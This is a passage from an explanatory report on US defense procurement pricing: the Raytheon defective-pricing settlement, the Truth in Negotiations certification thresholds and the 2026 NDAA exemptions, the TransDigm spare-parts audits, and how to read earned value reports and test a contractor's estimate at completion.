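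The higher payments also require proof that the firm acted knowingly. Let *p* now be the chance that the government proves the overpayment, and *r* the chance that it then proves knowledge. With a penalty equal to the overpayment, the firm's expected gain becomes *G*[1 − *p*(1 + *r*)]. If *r* is 1/2, *p* has to exceed 2/3, rather than 1/2, for the firm to expect a loss. Under triple damages, *p* has to exceed 1/2 rather than 1/3.

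A firm can also profit from carelessness. If it corrects only the mistakes that hurt it and an auditor finds one that helped it, the firm repays the money with interest but owes no penalty unless the government proves that the firm knew about the mistake.

### The Raytheon case

The Raytheon settlement of October 2024 is an unusually clear case because the company admitted what it had done. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*, Raytheon employees ran two schemes to defraud the Department of Defense. In 2012 and 2013, and again in 2017 and 2018, they gave negotiators false information to inflate the prices of two contracts made for a foreign partner's benefit, one for Patriot missile systems and the other to operate and maintain a radar system. The Department of Defense overpaid by $111.2 million.

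Prosecutors charged the company with two counts of major fraud but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The conditions included an independent monitor, a criminal penalty of $146.8 million and repayment of the $111.2 million.

Raytheon also paid $428 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act. The claims covered more contracts over a longer period, from 2009 to 2020. Besides the undisclosed labor and material costs, it admitted earning more profit than the parties had negotiated. Arnold & Porter's *The High Cost of Inaccurate Cost Information* (2024) reports that Raytheon found ways to do the work with less labor but did not disclose the savings when it recertified its data, and that it used a faulty method that overstated its labor costs. In all, it overcharged the government on 15 contracts. On a separate maintenance contract, it billed the same labor costs twice.

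The Department of Justice credited the $111.2 million toward Raytheon's civil settlement, so the two settlements together cost the company about $575 million. The rest of the $950 million reported in headlines was for bribing an official in Qatar and for related export violations.

DCAA's director said that auditors found signs of irregular conduct during a Truth in Negotiations audit and took them to the Inspector General and the Department of Justice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. DCAA later helped calculate the government's losses. Karen Atesoglu, a former Raytheon employee, also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers. She received $4.2 million, or 18 percent of the nearly $24 million that her suit brought in. The amount from her suit was about 6 percent of the civil settlement,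 and the rest came from other claims.

It isn't clear from the announcements whether the audit or the lawsuit came first, or which contracts each of them exposed. The government learned much of what had happened from people inside the company. Raytheon supplied some of the evidence against itself by investigating internally, disclosing facts that the government didn't know and identifying important documents, although before March 2022 it had been unreasonably slow to hand documents over.

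Cooperation made the settlement cheaper. About $219 million of the $428 million was restitution, so Raytheon paid roughly 1.95 times the agreed loss, well below the triple damages the law allows. A firm that expected to pay 1.95 times its gain would lose on average by cheating only if its chance of being caught was above 51 percent. Adding the criminal penalty raises the multiple to about 2.6 and lowers that threshold to 38 percent. These figures are rough because the criminal case covered only two of the contracts and the restitution includes the double billing. A discount for cooperation helps the government get evidence, but it also makes cheating less risky for a firm that expects to receive it.

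### How often certified data are defective

Muskopf handled 50 cases of alleged defective pricing and recovered more than $50 million. In her more than 30 years of experience, fraud was the exception, and she regards most failures to disclose data as oversights in large, complicated purchases. Her account is useful evidence of what these cases are like, but not of how common they are, because she saw only contracts on which DCAA had already reported a problem. Some of the oversights may also have been deliberate, since she notes that officials treat a failure to disclose as inadvertent unless they have evidence otherwise.

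Raytheon, one of the largest contractors, admitted submitting false data on at least 15 contracts over about eleven years. We can't calculate from these admissions how often its data was false without knowing how many contracts it certified in those years and how many of the others were accurate.

Audit results have the same problem, because DCAA doesn't choose contracts at random. Its local offices follow selection plans from headquarters and also take requests from contracting officers, who may ask for an audit because something looks wrong. Within an audit, auditors concentrate on the costs that look most suspicious. In a case study by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the auditors compare the proposed cost of each part of the work with what the contractor spent. A large underrun could mean that the contractor hid lower cost data or that it worked efficiently. And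 a firm that padded its estimate and then wasted the extra money would show no underrun.

Targeting audits is a sensible way to recover money, but it makes the results hard to generalize. Suppose DCAA audits 100 of 1,000 certified contracts and proves defects in 24. The true defect rate could be 5 percent or 40 percent. At 5 percent, 50 contracts are defective, and DCAA chose well enough to audit 30 of them and proved defects in 24. At 40 percent, 400 are defective, and DCAA chose no better than chance, audited 40 of them and missed the defects in 16.

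Officials also don't pursue every defect they find. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Contracting Professionals Smart Guide*, DCAA normally doesn't pursue a price adjustment below $50,000 or 5 percent of the contract price, whichever is less, unless the same problem keeps recurring or comes from a weakness in the contractor's system. And a defect may bring no refund because the government can't prove it relied on the data, as in the Pratt & Whitney case. Counting refunds therefore misses some false data. Counting audit findings can overstate the amount, because some findings are rejected when challenged. In the Alloy Surfaces case, DCAA recommended recovering $12.6 million, but the government recovered nothing.

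Even a complete count of overstatements would not show how many were honest mistakes. DCAA tells its auditors not to design their procedures to look for understatements, so the errors they find will tend to be ones that favor the contractor, even if it makes errors in both directions equally often. The engine contract is a rare case in which the board weighed both overstatements and understatements, and the understatements were larger.

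To estimate a base rate, DCAA would have to choose certified contracts at random, audit them to the same depth and report the clean results along with the defects. It would also have to look for understatements as carefully as overstatements. Random audits would recover less money per audit than targeted ones, but every certified contract would have some chance of being audited, including those that look normal.

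## Setting a price when certified data are not required

A refund for defective data helps only a buyer who received certified data. Many purchases from a single supplier don't require certified data, and in December 2025 Congress widened the exceptions.

### Five ways to avoid certification

Sellers don't have to certify their data when a contract's price is below a dollar threshold. Above it, section 3703 of the U.S. Code exempts prices that result from adequate competition, prices set by law or regulation, and commercial products and services. The head of the buying organization can also waive the requirement in exceptional cases. Under the U.S. Code's *Required Cost or Pricing Data and Certification*, a waiver for a prime contract doesn't release its subcontractors from their duties unless the official waives those too and explains why in writing.

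Competition and regulation can keep a price down without anyone seeing the seller's costs. Neither a contract's small size nor a waiver protects the buyer in this way, and a commercial market does so only if the seller has competitors in it.

The U.S. Code's *Cost or Pricing Data on Below-threshold Contracts* lets the head of an agency require certified data for a contract below the threshold if the data are necessary to judge the price. But the agency head must give written reasons and can't delegate the decision, so this power is unlikely to be used for a $40,000 order of valves. The agency head also can't require certified data for commercial items, or when competition or regulation has set the price.

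### From $100,000 to $10 million

The 1962 Act applied to contracts above $100,000, roughly $1.1 million in today's money. Congress set the threshold at $500,000 in 1994, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $750,000 by 2015. The U.S. Code's *Cost or pricing data* (2020) sets it at $2 million for contracts made after June 30, 2018. For contracts made after June 30, 2026, the threshold is $10 million.

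The working threshold for a contract made in the months before the July 2026 rise is $2.5 million, the figure in Inside Government Contracts (2026). The statute itself gives $2 million for contracts made on or before June 30, 2026. The difference is an inflation adjustment, which the statute requires every five years. The October 2025 adjustment raised the figure in the purchasing regulation to $2.5 million, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold*. When Congress amended the statute two months later, it wrote in the unadjusted $2 million. A literal reader could argue that this brought the old figure back, but the regulation kept $2.5 million.

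Both the $2.5 million and $10 million thresholds will remain in use for years, because the date of the prime contract decides which one applies to a subcontract. A subcontract signed in 2027 under a prime contract from May 2026 still requires certified data above $2.5 million. The rule for changes to existing contracts is less clear. The statute sets a $10 million threshold for changes to prime contracts, regardless of the contract's date, but Inside Government Contracts advises that a change to an older contract can still require certification at $2.5 million.

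### Sections 812 and 1826

The latest rise came in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Two other sections of the Act reduce the data the Department receives even on large contracts.

Section 812 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a program for contracts above $50 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Program to Accelerate Contracting and Pricing Processes*, officials are to judge the price from actual cost and price information on the Department's earlier purchases of the same or similar products, and to ask contractors for less new data. This could work well for the next lot of a missile if the Department has certified costs from the last one. But each purchase made without new data means the next officer has older data to work from. If labor falls from 1,000 hours per missile to 800 over three lots bought this way, the officer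 will still be pricing the missile at 1,000 hours.

The Department has also issued a guide to a policy it calls TINA Lite. The guide covers how contracting officers plan purchases under the policy, obtain approval and make the purchases (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Releases TINA Lite Policy & Implementation Guide*).

Section 1826 is broader, exempting products and services sold by "nontraditional defense contractors" from the requirement for certified data, whatever the contract's value. It also exempts them from the government's rules on allowable costs and from its requirements for business systems, including earned value systems. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* says they are exempt from should-cost reviews too, so officers lose one of their better tools for questioning an inefficient seller.

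The term "nontraditional" covers more than startups because the legal test depends on a firm's history with the Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how contractors assign costs to contracts. Under the U.S. Code, a firm is nontraditional if it is not performing any Department contract or subcontract subject to the full set of standards, and has not done so for at least a year before the Department seeks offers. According to The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), every small business qualifies, and so do foreign manufacturers of any size. A large American company can also qualify if all its recent defense work was competitive, commercial or too small for full coverage. The same Act raises the contract value at which the standards can apply from $2.5 million to $35 million, so more firms will qualify.

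According to the law firm PilieroMazza, George Mason University's Baroni Center estimated in 2025 that only 7.5 percent of existing defense suppliers could not qualify. The 7.5 percent is a share of firms, not of spending, and probably includes most of the largest contractors. Even so, the test doesn't depend on whether a firm has competitors, so a supplier with a monopoly on one valve can pass it.

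The exemption has been in force since the Act became law, because it doesn't depend on new regulations. But The Government Contractor reported in June 2026 that the Department had not yet updated its regulations and that most contracting officers didn't know about the exemption, so firms had to claim it themselves. Two lawyers who advise contractors wrote the article, and they favor a broad reading of the exemption. Future regulations could narrow that reading, for example by treating all the companies in a corporate family as one firm.

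The Department can still require the data in a particular case. The head of the contracting activity has to justify this in writing, and the Department must notify Congress within 60 days. Few buying offices will do that for a routine purchase.

### Items "of a type" sold to the public

The commercial exception once let a seller avoid certification only if its price was based on an established catalog or market price for an item it sold to the public in substantial quantities. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 loosened the definition of a commercial item to include anything "of a type" that the public or private firms customarily used, provided the seller had sold it to them or merely offered it for sale. In 1996, another law exempted all commercial items from certification.

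Congress had a good reason for this, because the Department wanted computers and electronics from companies that had never kept accounts for the government and did not want to start. But officials read "of a type" to mean that the military item need not be identical to anything on the market. A pump for a bomber can qualify because airlines buy similar pumps, even if no airline has ever bought that one. The definition also covers some items that the seller has modified for the military.

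An officer can tell little from an item's type about whether anyone bargained over its price. An officer buying a pump from its only maker, for example, has no rival offer, whatever type of item the pump is.

Officers in this position often compare the offer with what the Department paid last time. This can catch a sudden increase, but it assumes that the earlier price was reasonable. Suppose a seller first charges $5,000 for a part that costs $1,000 to make, and each later officer accepts any rise of up to 3 percent. After ten more purchases the price could reach about $6,720, with every officer having found it reasonable compared with the previous price.

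### The TransDigm audits

TransDigm buys companies that make specialized aircraft parts that no other company supplies, and it encourages them to charge what customers will pay. In 2019 the Inspector General reported on 47 TransDigm parts that the Department had bought under 113 contracts. Profit was 11 percent of cost on one contract and between 17 and 4,451 percent on the rest.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) covered 107 parts on 153 contracts worth a total of $38.3 million. The buyer was the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies most of the military's spare parts. At the request of Congress, the auditors picked contracts from 2017 to mid-2019 within narrow value ranges. One range was $600,000 to $750,000, just below the certification threshold in force until July 2018. The sample was not random, and it included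 only 3 percent of the contracts that TransDigm received from the Department in the period.

Contracting officers had asked for cost data on 27 of the 153 contracts, and TransDigm's companies supplied the data for two of those 27. The officers did not ask for cost data on the other 126 contracts. Regulations at the time made cost data the last thing an officer should try.

The auditors later obtained cost data from TransDigm for 152 of the contracts. They checked material costs against purchase orders and invoices and tested the labor and overhead figures. They added a 15 percent profit to the cost of each part and treated anything above that as excess. By this measure, TransDigm earned at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 150 contracts, which was more than half the value of the whole sample.

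Some of the percentages in the audit look extreme because they measure profit against cost rather than price. In the auditors' example, a part costs $70 to make and sells for $1,000, so the profit is 1,329 percent of the cost but 93 percent of the price. The dollar amounts are the same either way and are a better guide to what the government lost.

The officers had mostly followed the rules. On 104 contracts they justified the price by comparing it with an earlier price. In January 2018, one officer accepted a price for a quick-disconnect coupling because the Department had paid the same in May 2017. The auditors put the excess profit at almost 1,700 percent of cost.

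Nominal competition didn't help much either. DLA awarded 16 of the contracts competitively. At least 13 of these must have included excess profit, because the auditors found only two contracts in the whole sample without any and lacked data for one more. Firms that could have made the parts sometimes didn't bid.

The audit's evidence on takeovers is weaker, because the auditors didn't allow for changes in the cost of materials or other economic conditions. They could compare the prices of 46 parts before and after TransDigm bought the manufacturer, and 44 of the parts cost more at the first purchase after the takeover. For 31 of those, the price rose faster than it had before. The price of one battery charger had been rising by 2.3 percent a year, and it rose 60 percent in the year that spanned the takeover.

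Their method also exaggerates long-run increases, because they divided the total rise by the number of years instead of compounding. They reported that the price of one coupling rose by 19.4 percent a year before the takeover and 219.5 percent a year in the 26 years after the last purchase from the old owner. The compound rates are about 14 and 17 percent. The price still rose to 58 times its earlier level over those 26 years, but its growth rate changed much less under the new owner than they reported.

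DLA had classed only four of the 153 contracts as commercial, so TransDigm avoided certification mainly because the contracts were small. Only 90 of TransDigm's 5,113 contracts were above $750,000, though they accounted for more than half of the money. Those 90 were worth $300.4 million together, so at most 30 of them can have exceeded $10 million, and at least two thirds would fall at or below the new $10 million threshold.

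### TransDigm's reply

TransDigm officials argued that a fixed-price offer with a profit above 15 percent can be better value than a rival offer with a lower profit. The DoD Office of Inspector General agreed and said it had not proposed a ceiling on profit. The 15 percent figure came from the legal limit on fees for research under cost-reimbursement contracts. TransDigm sold at fixed prices and bore the risk of cost overruns, so it could reasonably expect to earn more.

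A higher profit benchmark, however, changes the result little. TransDigm's officials said that comparable firms earned profits of 8 to 22 percent. The audit's totals imply that the parts cost about $15.2 million to make. Allowing a profit of 22 percent of cost reduces the excess from $20.8 million to roughly $19.7 million, and allowing 22 percent of the price, which is more generous, reduces it to about $18.8 million.

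TransDigm's data also included interest and taxes, which the auditors removed because the government's cost rules don't allow them. These are real expenses, and the company was free to cover them in a fixed price. But they would have had to total about $18 million to eliminate the excess, more than all the costs the auditors counted.

There is also a reason not to treat the interest like the cost of steel. TransDigm borrows to buy companies at a premium, and those companies are valuable partly because they have no competitors. A buyer who accepts the interest as a cost therefore helps pay for the seller's monopoly.

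TransDigm's best argument is that it charges what both commercial and government customers are willing to pay. Thirteen of the 19 companies in the audit made around 10 percent or less of their sales directly to the Department. If airlines pay the same prices, TransDigm isn't singling out the military. But an airline with a grounded plane and one possible supplier is in much the same position as the Air Force, so equal prices would not show that competition had held the price down.

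The officials said that supplying cost data was difficult because the companies' accounting systems don't track costs by part in the way the government wants. This explanation deserves some weight, especially because the auditors received figures for parts that TransDigm had already delivered, while a contracting officer has to decide beforehand. Still, DLA bought many of these parts repeatedly, and the company eventually produced costs for 106 of the 107.

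### Beyond TransDigm

TransDigm may be an extreme case, but the Department has also failed to get fair prices from other suppliers. In an earlier review, the Inspector General counted 32 reports on spare parts prices since 1998. The Department had failed to get fair prices in 20 of them and had succeeded in three. Auditors tend to look where they suspect trouble, so these numbers don't show how often the Department overpays. A 2015 audit of Meggitt, which makes aircraft brakes, gives a better picture of one supplier because the auditors drew a statistical sample. They found that DLA had not obtained a fair price for 51 of 54 parts. Audits of General Electric and Rolls-Royce parts were mostly favorable.

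GAO's *Spare Parts Contracts* (2021) examined 136 DLA sole-source parts contracts from fiscal 2015 to 2019. Of these, 77 were for commercial items, so DLA could not require certified data and used other data. It waived certification for two because it urgently needed the parts, and it obtained certified data for the remaining 57. The commercial exception mattered far more in this group than in the TransDigm sample.

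GAO didn't find a refusal rate to compare with TransDigm's 25 out of 27. It examined ten contracts from fiscal 2019 and found that delays in getting data had slowed seven of them. On one contract the delay was 1,154 days. The Department began recording outright refusals in March 2019, but the record left out sellers that kept promising data and not sending them. Officers told GAO that they had still been able to determine whether the prices were reasonable. That isn't very reassuring, since officers had reached the same conclusion about all 153 contracts in the TransDigm audit.

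The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of C‑17 Spare Parts Pricing* (2024) shows that access to costs isn't enough to ensure reasonable prices. Boeing bought spare parts for the C-17 transport aircraft, and the Air Force reimbursed it. After a hotline complaint about a soap dispenser, the auditors examined 46 parts. They found that the Air Force paid reasonable prices for nine and unreasonable prices for 12, and they couldn't reach a conclusion about the other 25. The soap dispenser cost more than 80 times as much as a commercially available one.

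The proven overpayment was $992,856, about 2 percent of what the 46 parts cost, though the 25 unresolved parts made up almost half of that cost. The Air Force did not check Boeing's parts data before negotiating, watch for price increases during the contract, or review invoices for reasonable prices before paying. DCAA's check before payment only confirms that an invoice's number and amount match its supporting documents, so an invoice for a grossly overpriced soap dispenser can pass.

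### The case for asking for less

Firms that sell mainly to private customers often have no accounting system that meets the government's rules, and building one can cost more than a first defense contract would earn. According to National Law Review, section 1826 should let many of them sell to the Department without that expense. If more firms bid, competition could lower prices more than an audit would. Contracting officers would also spend less time collecting and checking data.

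The delays GAO found are some evidence for the last point, but they included delays in getting uncertified data, which officers may still need when a contract is exempt. Raising the threshold doesn't save much time if the officer asks for the same figures without the certificate.

It is too early to tell whether the exemption attracts new suppliers. An older pilot program might offer better evidence. It exempts small and nontraditional firms from certification on contracts below $7.5 million if the Department chose them on technical merit, and in 2021 Congress ordered a plan to collect and analyze data on how officials used it. A useful study would compare purchases under the pilot with similar purchases outside it on the number of first-time bidders, the time to award and the prices. Counting exempt firms wouldn't be enough, because some might have sold to the Department anyway.

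The consulting firm BRG warns that contracting officers will carry more of the pricing risk and that traditional contractors may move work to exempt subcontractors. The Government Contractor describes how this could happen within one corporate group. An American company sells to the Department and buys major components from a foreign affiliate that is exempt, so the affiliate doesn't certify the costs behind its price.

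A threshold makes sense if certification costs more than it saves on smaller contracts. Suppose preparing and auditing the data costs $200,000. If cost analysis usually lowers a price by 4 percent, certification pays for itself only on contracts above $5 million. If certification had removed all the excess that the auditors found at TransDigm, about 54 percent of the sample's value, it would have paid for itself on a contract of less than $400,000. These assumptions are generous, because a monopolist may disclose its costs and still refuse to lower its price. But they suggest that the threshold should be far lower for a supplier without rivals than for one with them.

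The exemptions are therefore easiest to defend for a new firm entering a competitive market. Section 1826 would be better if it ended, or required a fresh decision, once the Department came to depend on the firm as its only source.

### What a buyer can still find out

Suppose a contracting officer needs 20 valves for an aircraft. The only supplier wants $5,000 each, up from $4,850 at the last purchase, and doesn't have to certify its cost or pricing data.

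The officer can start by asking for sales records and uncertified cost data. Sales records would show whether other customers paid $5,000, and for how many valves. Cost data would show the profit, although the officer has no certificate to rely on if the data are wrong. The data may also lack detail. On the two TransDigm contracts, officers received less detailed data than the auditors got later, and both parts still carried excess profit. Under rules that GAO says the Department issued in March 2026, sellers must answer such requests within ten days if the solicitation includes the relevant provision. Officers must record missed deadlines and take refusals to their superiors. A refusal is worth recording, but an officer could have learned little from one about a TransDigm part, since nearly all the parts carried excess profit whether or not anyone had asked for data.

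Older prices can reveal more than the last one. If the Department bought the valve for $900 in 2009, when three firms made it, the officer can allow for inflation and ask the seller to explain the rest of the increase. In one audit, DLA had paid a company called Ontic up to 831 percent more than it had previously paid other suppliers for the same parts. A price from a competitive period shows roughly when the price stopped following costs, though not what the valve costs to make today.

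An engineer can compare the valve with similar ones or estimate from a drawing how much metal and machining it needs. Such an estimate may be wrong by 30 percent, which is too inaccurate to tell a 15 percent profit from a 25 percent one but good enough to expose a price five times the cost.

The officer can also learn something about a seller's costs, without seeing its books, by asking for quotes at two quantities. Suppose the seller offers 20 valves for $100,000 or 200 for $600,000. The extra 180 valves would cost the Department $500,000, or about $2,780 each. Since a seller won't normally make additional valves at a loss, they probably cost the seller no more than that to make.

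Combining orders can also lower the price. In 2017 the Department bought a handful of parts from one TransDigm company, Aero Fluid Products, on 31 separate contracts worth $4.04 million in total. A single contract for that amount would have been well above the certification threshold at the time, but it would be below today's threshold of $10 million, so the increase has weakened this remedy. TransDigm also turned down some larger contracts because the Department couldn't say how many parts it would order.

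Finding another manufacturer takes longer but can produce a competing price. By March 2021, one DLA office had considered 971 TransDigm parts for reverse engineering, or working out how to make a part by examining an existing one. It approved 394 as candidates and rejected 541 because of the part's complexity, the cost of testing or the age of the aircraft. Ownership of the designs can also be an obstacle. DLA didn't know who owned the technical data for 62 of the 107 parts in the 2021 audit.

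The Department also wants to see contractors' costs more directly. In August 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered the development of software to automate access to contractors' financial systems, as Jamison (2026) reports in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*. Officials could then see what a firm has recorded without waiting for it to prepare a proposal. The software would help less with a company that doesn't record costs by part.

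If the aircraft can't wait, the officer may have to pay the $5,000. The officer should then record in the file that this was the best price available and that nobody established what the valve cost to make, so that the next officer doesn't use $5,000 as proof that $5,150 is reasonable.

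## Reading an earned value report

Even if the Department's new software showed officials a contractor's accounts live, they would see only what the firm had spent, which is a poor measure of progress. GAO's *What EVM Is* gives the example of a firm that has agreed to lay four miles of railroad track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, it has laid only one mile and spent $2 million. An even pace would have cost $3 million by then, so the firm seems to be saving money if officials look only at its spending. At its current rate, though, the whole job will take 12 weeks and cost $8 million.

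The first comparison leaves out earned value. The budget for each mile was $1 million, so the firm has earned $1 million, no matter what it spent. It should have earned $3 million by now, so it is behind schedule. It spent $2 million to earn $1 million, so it is also over budget. Because earned value measures every task by its budget in dollars, a manager can also add up work as different as track, cabling and software.

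### Dividing a contract into work packages

Suppose a contractor is developing a radar with a budget at completion of $100 million. It first breaks the job into the products it must deliver, such as the antenna and the software, then divides each product into smaller parts. At a chosen level, it makes one manager responsible for each part and records that part's actual costs.

The manager divides near-term work into work packages, which GAO's *EVM Process* describes as detailed tasks that typically last four to six weeks. Each has a budget, dates and a rule for crediting progress. Later work stays in larger planning packages, which also have budgets and dates, until the contractor knows enough to plan it in detail. A large project may have more than 100,000 work packages, according to Christensen's *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion* (1999).

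The contractor then adds up the budgets month by month to get the baseline. The running total usually forms an S-shaped curve, because spending starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and tapers off at the end.

The baseline leaves out the fee and the management reserve, which is money set aside for unexpected problems and is often 5 to 10 percent of the contract. Managers can move money from the reserve into the baseline when a new problem comes up, but they may not use it to cover an existing overrun. If the radar contract has a $7 million reserve and an $8 million fee, its price is $115 million, but the percentages in the report refer only to the $100 million baseline.

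### How work earns credit

A finished work package earns exactly its budget. An antenna frame budgeted at $400,000 earns $400,000, whether it cost $300,000 or $600,000 to build. Unfinished packages are harder to credit, and contractors use several rules for them.

Suppose one package on the radar contract is software with a budget of $1 million. According to the schedule, it should be 70 percent complete. The programmers have reached the first milestone, which is worth 30 percent, and their manager thinks they have done 60 percent of the work.

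| Rule | How the package earns credit | Credit so far | Room for opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | Everything at the finish | $0 | Whether the work is finished |
| 50/50 | Half at the start and half at the finish | $500,000 | Whether the work has started or finished |
| Weighted milestones | A fixed share at each milestone | $300,000 | The weights, and whether the work has reached a milestone |
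| Percent complete by judgement | The manager's estimate | $600,000 | Almost all of the credit |
| Level of effort | The planned amount, as time passes | $700,000 | Whether the work belongs under this rule |

The same half-written software can therefore earn anywhere from $0 to $700,000 depending on the rule, so the contractor has to choose the rule before the work starts. DoD (2019) also expects the contractor to set objective completion criteria in advance and tie them to the contract's technical requirements.

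The 0/100 rule works well for a package that starts and finishes within one month. On a six-month package, it would show no progress until the end. The 50/50 rule suits packages that run into a second month. It gives some packages too much credit and others too little, but these errors partly cancel out if there are many small packages at different stages. Weighted milestones are better for longer packages, if the contractor expects to reach at least one each month. For repetitive work, the contractor can count finished units, such as miles of track.

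Estimating percent complete by judgement leaves the most room for optimism. Humphreys & Associates' *Earned Value Assessment and the Percent Complete Technique* (2013) describes how overestimates come to light when a package is nearly finished and it may be too late to correct the overrun. Many projects cap the credit at 90 percent or less until the work is complete, but according to the paper this did little to solve the problem. It recommends dividing the package into items with their own budgets and completion criteria before work begins. If the $1 million software package consists of 20 modules worth $50,000 each and the programmers have finished nine, it earns $450,000. The manager still reports a percentage, which anyone can check by counting the finished modules.

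Level of effort is for work with no measurable product, such as program management. The work earns its planned value even if nobody does it, so the manager has nothing to judge each month, but the rule doesn't measure progress. CMS's *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, guidance from the federal agency that runs Medicare, says the rule offers no benefit over comparing planned with actual spending. A related rule avoids this problem for some supporting work, such as weld inspection, which can earn credit in proportion to the welding.

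According to DoD's *Policy and Guidance*, the industry standard allows level of effort only for work that is impractical to measure. GAO suggests a closer look if level of effort covers more than 15 percent of a program's budget. Contractors may be tempted to use it more widely because it takes little work. *A Program Managers Guide* (Malone and Edwards, 2019) warns that some prime contractors use it for subcontractors' work, so the report shows how fast the subcontractor is spending money but not what it has accomplished.

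### The quantities and their formulas

Contractors send the report at least monthly. Under DoD's *Integrated Program Management Data and Analysis Report (IPMDAR)* (2021), it consists of cost data, a schedule and a narrative that explains the results. The contractor's program manager, or a delegate, signs it to confirm that the information is authoritative and that the contractor uses it to manage the program. Under TINA, by contrast, the contractor certifies that the data are accurate, complete and current.

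Suppose the radar contract is halfway through its schedule. The formulas below are standard and appear on SPA's *2025 ICEEA Triple Gold Card* (2025), a reference card for cost analysts.

| Quantity | Meaning or formula | Radar contract |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at completion (BAC) | Total budget for the planned work | $100 million |
| Planned value (PV) | Budget for the work due by now | $50 million |
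| Earned value (EV) | Budget for the work completed by now | $40 million |
| Actual cost (AC) | Cost of the work completed by now | $50 million |
| Cost variance | EV − AC | −$10 million |
| Schedule variance | EV − PV | −$10 million |
| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV ÷ AC | 0.80 |
| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV ÷ PV | 0.80 |
| Percent complete | EV ÷ BAC | 40% |
| Percent spent | AC ÷ BAC | 50% |
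| Estimate at completion (EAC) | AC + forecast cost of the remaining work | $108 million |
| Variance at completion | BAC − EAC | −$8 million |
| To-complete index | (BAC − EV) ÷ (EAC − AC) | 1.03 |

Older reports use different names for three of these. As GAO's *Contract Performance Reports* explains, planned value is the budgeted cost of work scheduled (BCWS), earned value is the budgeted cost of work performed (BCWP), and actual cost is the actual cost of work performed (ACWP).

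The contractor planned to spend $50 million by now and has spent $50 million, but it has completed work budgeted at only $40 million. Comparing spending with budget would not reveal this shortfall. Each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and the contractor has finished 80 percent of the work that was due.

The schedule variance is in dollars, which makes it hard to relate to a delivery date. *Practical calculation of delays and cost overruns* (Kanabar, Leybourne and Warburton, 2009) describes a rough conversion. If the radar was supposed to take 20 months, the average planned value is $5 million a month, so a shortfall of $10 million means a delay of about two months. The real delay depends on which work is late. If the whole program is waiting for one cheap part, delivery may slip by more than two months, while late work that nothing else depends on may not delay delivery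 at all.

The schedule index also becomes less informative as the work nears completion. Once the radar is finished, the contractor has earned the full $100 million, and the index returns to 1.00 even if the radar is two years late. The cost index doesn't recover this way, because the contractor has already spent the extra money.

Both indices depend on how much credit the contractor's managers give unfinished work. If they were too generous and the true earned value is $36 million, the cost index falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Level-of-effort work can also hide poor performance, because it automatically earns its planned value. If it accounts for $10 million of the planned value so far, the measurable work earned only $30 million of the $40 million planned, and its schedule index is 0.75, compared with 0.80 overall.

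### Forecasting the final cost

The contractor still has $60 million of budgeted work to do. To forecast the final cost, an analyst divides that amount by an assumed efficiency and adds the $50 million already spent. The simplest assumption is that the contractor will continue to get 80 cents of work from each dollar:

$50 million + ($60 million ÷ 0.80) = $125 million

A second forecast uses both indices. They multiply to 0.64, which gives:

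$50 million + ($60 million ÷ 0.64) = $143.75 million

The forecast includes the schedule index because catching up makes the same work cost more. Fleming and Koppelman (1996), in *Forecasting the final cost and schedule results*, point out that managers who fall behind often pay for overtime and extra staff. Multiplying the indices allows for this only crudely, since it assumes the same penalty whether or not the contractor tries to catch up.

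Analysts often treat the two results as a range. GAO's *Project Future Performance* describes the first as typically the lowest forecast and the second as usually the highest, based on studies of past programs. Both depend on how much earned value the contractor credits. If the true earned value were $36 million instead of the reported $40 million, the first forecast would be about $139 million instead of $125 million, so overstating earned value by $4 million would understate the expected final cost by about $14 million.

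### What a forecast of $108 million requires

The contractor's own forecast is $108 million, well below the range. This may still be right, because the contractor knows things about the remaining work that the indices don't capture. But if the final cost is to be $108 million, the contractor has $58 million left to do $60 million of work:

$60 million ÷ $58 million = 1.03

The contractor has gotten 80 cents of work from each dollar so far and would have to get $1.03 from each dollar for the rest of the contract, an improvement of 29 percent. The $125 million forecast requires no improvement, because it allows $75 million for the remaining $60 million of work, which is again an efficiency of 0.80.

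GAO's *Analyze Performance* offers a rule of thumb that a forecast is too optimistic if it requires an efficiency more than five percentage points above the cost index. Here the gap is 23 points, and the contractor would have to raise its forecast to about $121 million to bring the gap down to five.

Christensen also suggests comparing the overrun to date with the forecast final overrun, which leads to the same conclusion. The contractor has already overrun by $10 million but forecasts a final overrun of $8 million, so it expects to finish the remaining work $2 million under budget. He applies both tests to the Navy's A-12 aircraft. In April 1990 its contractors had a cost index of 0.76, but they needed 1.04 on the remaining work to meet their forecast of $4.4 billion. A forecast based on the cost index alone was about $5.3 billion. The Secretary of Defense canceled the aircraft the following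 January, so neither forecast could be checked against a final cost.

An overseer should ask about this gap before anything else in the report. The calculation takes a minute and uses only the contractor's figures, so the contractor can't dismiss it as an outsider's estimate. The contractor should be able to say what will change to make the remaining work so much cheaper, whereas the two sides could argue for months about whether $108 million is realistic.

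A good answer would include evidence the overseer can check. Suppose the contractor says that $8 million of its costs came from a test failure that won't happen again. Without the failure, the completed work would have cost $42 million, for an efficiency of 0.95. At that efficiency, the remaining work would cost $63 million and the whole contract $113 million. This would account for most of the difference between $125 million and $108 million, but the contractor would still have to explain the last $5 million.

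The overseer can also ask which of the remaining costs are already fixed. If $20 million of the remaining budget is for parts the contractor has ordered at the budgeted price, it can't save anything on them. It would then have to do the other $40 million of work for $38 million, which raises the required efficiency to 1.05.

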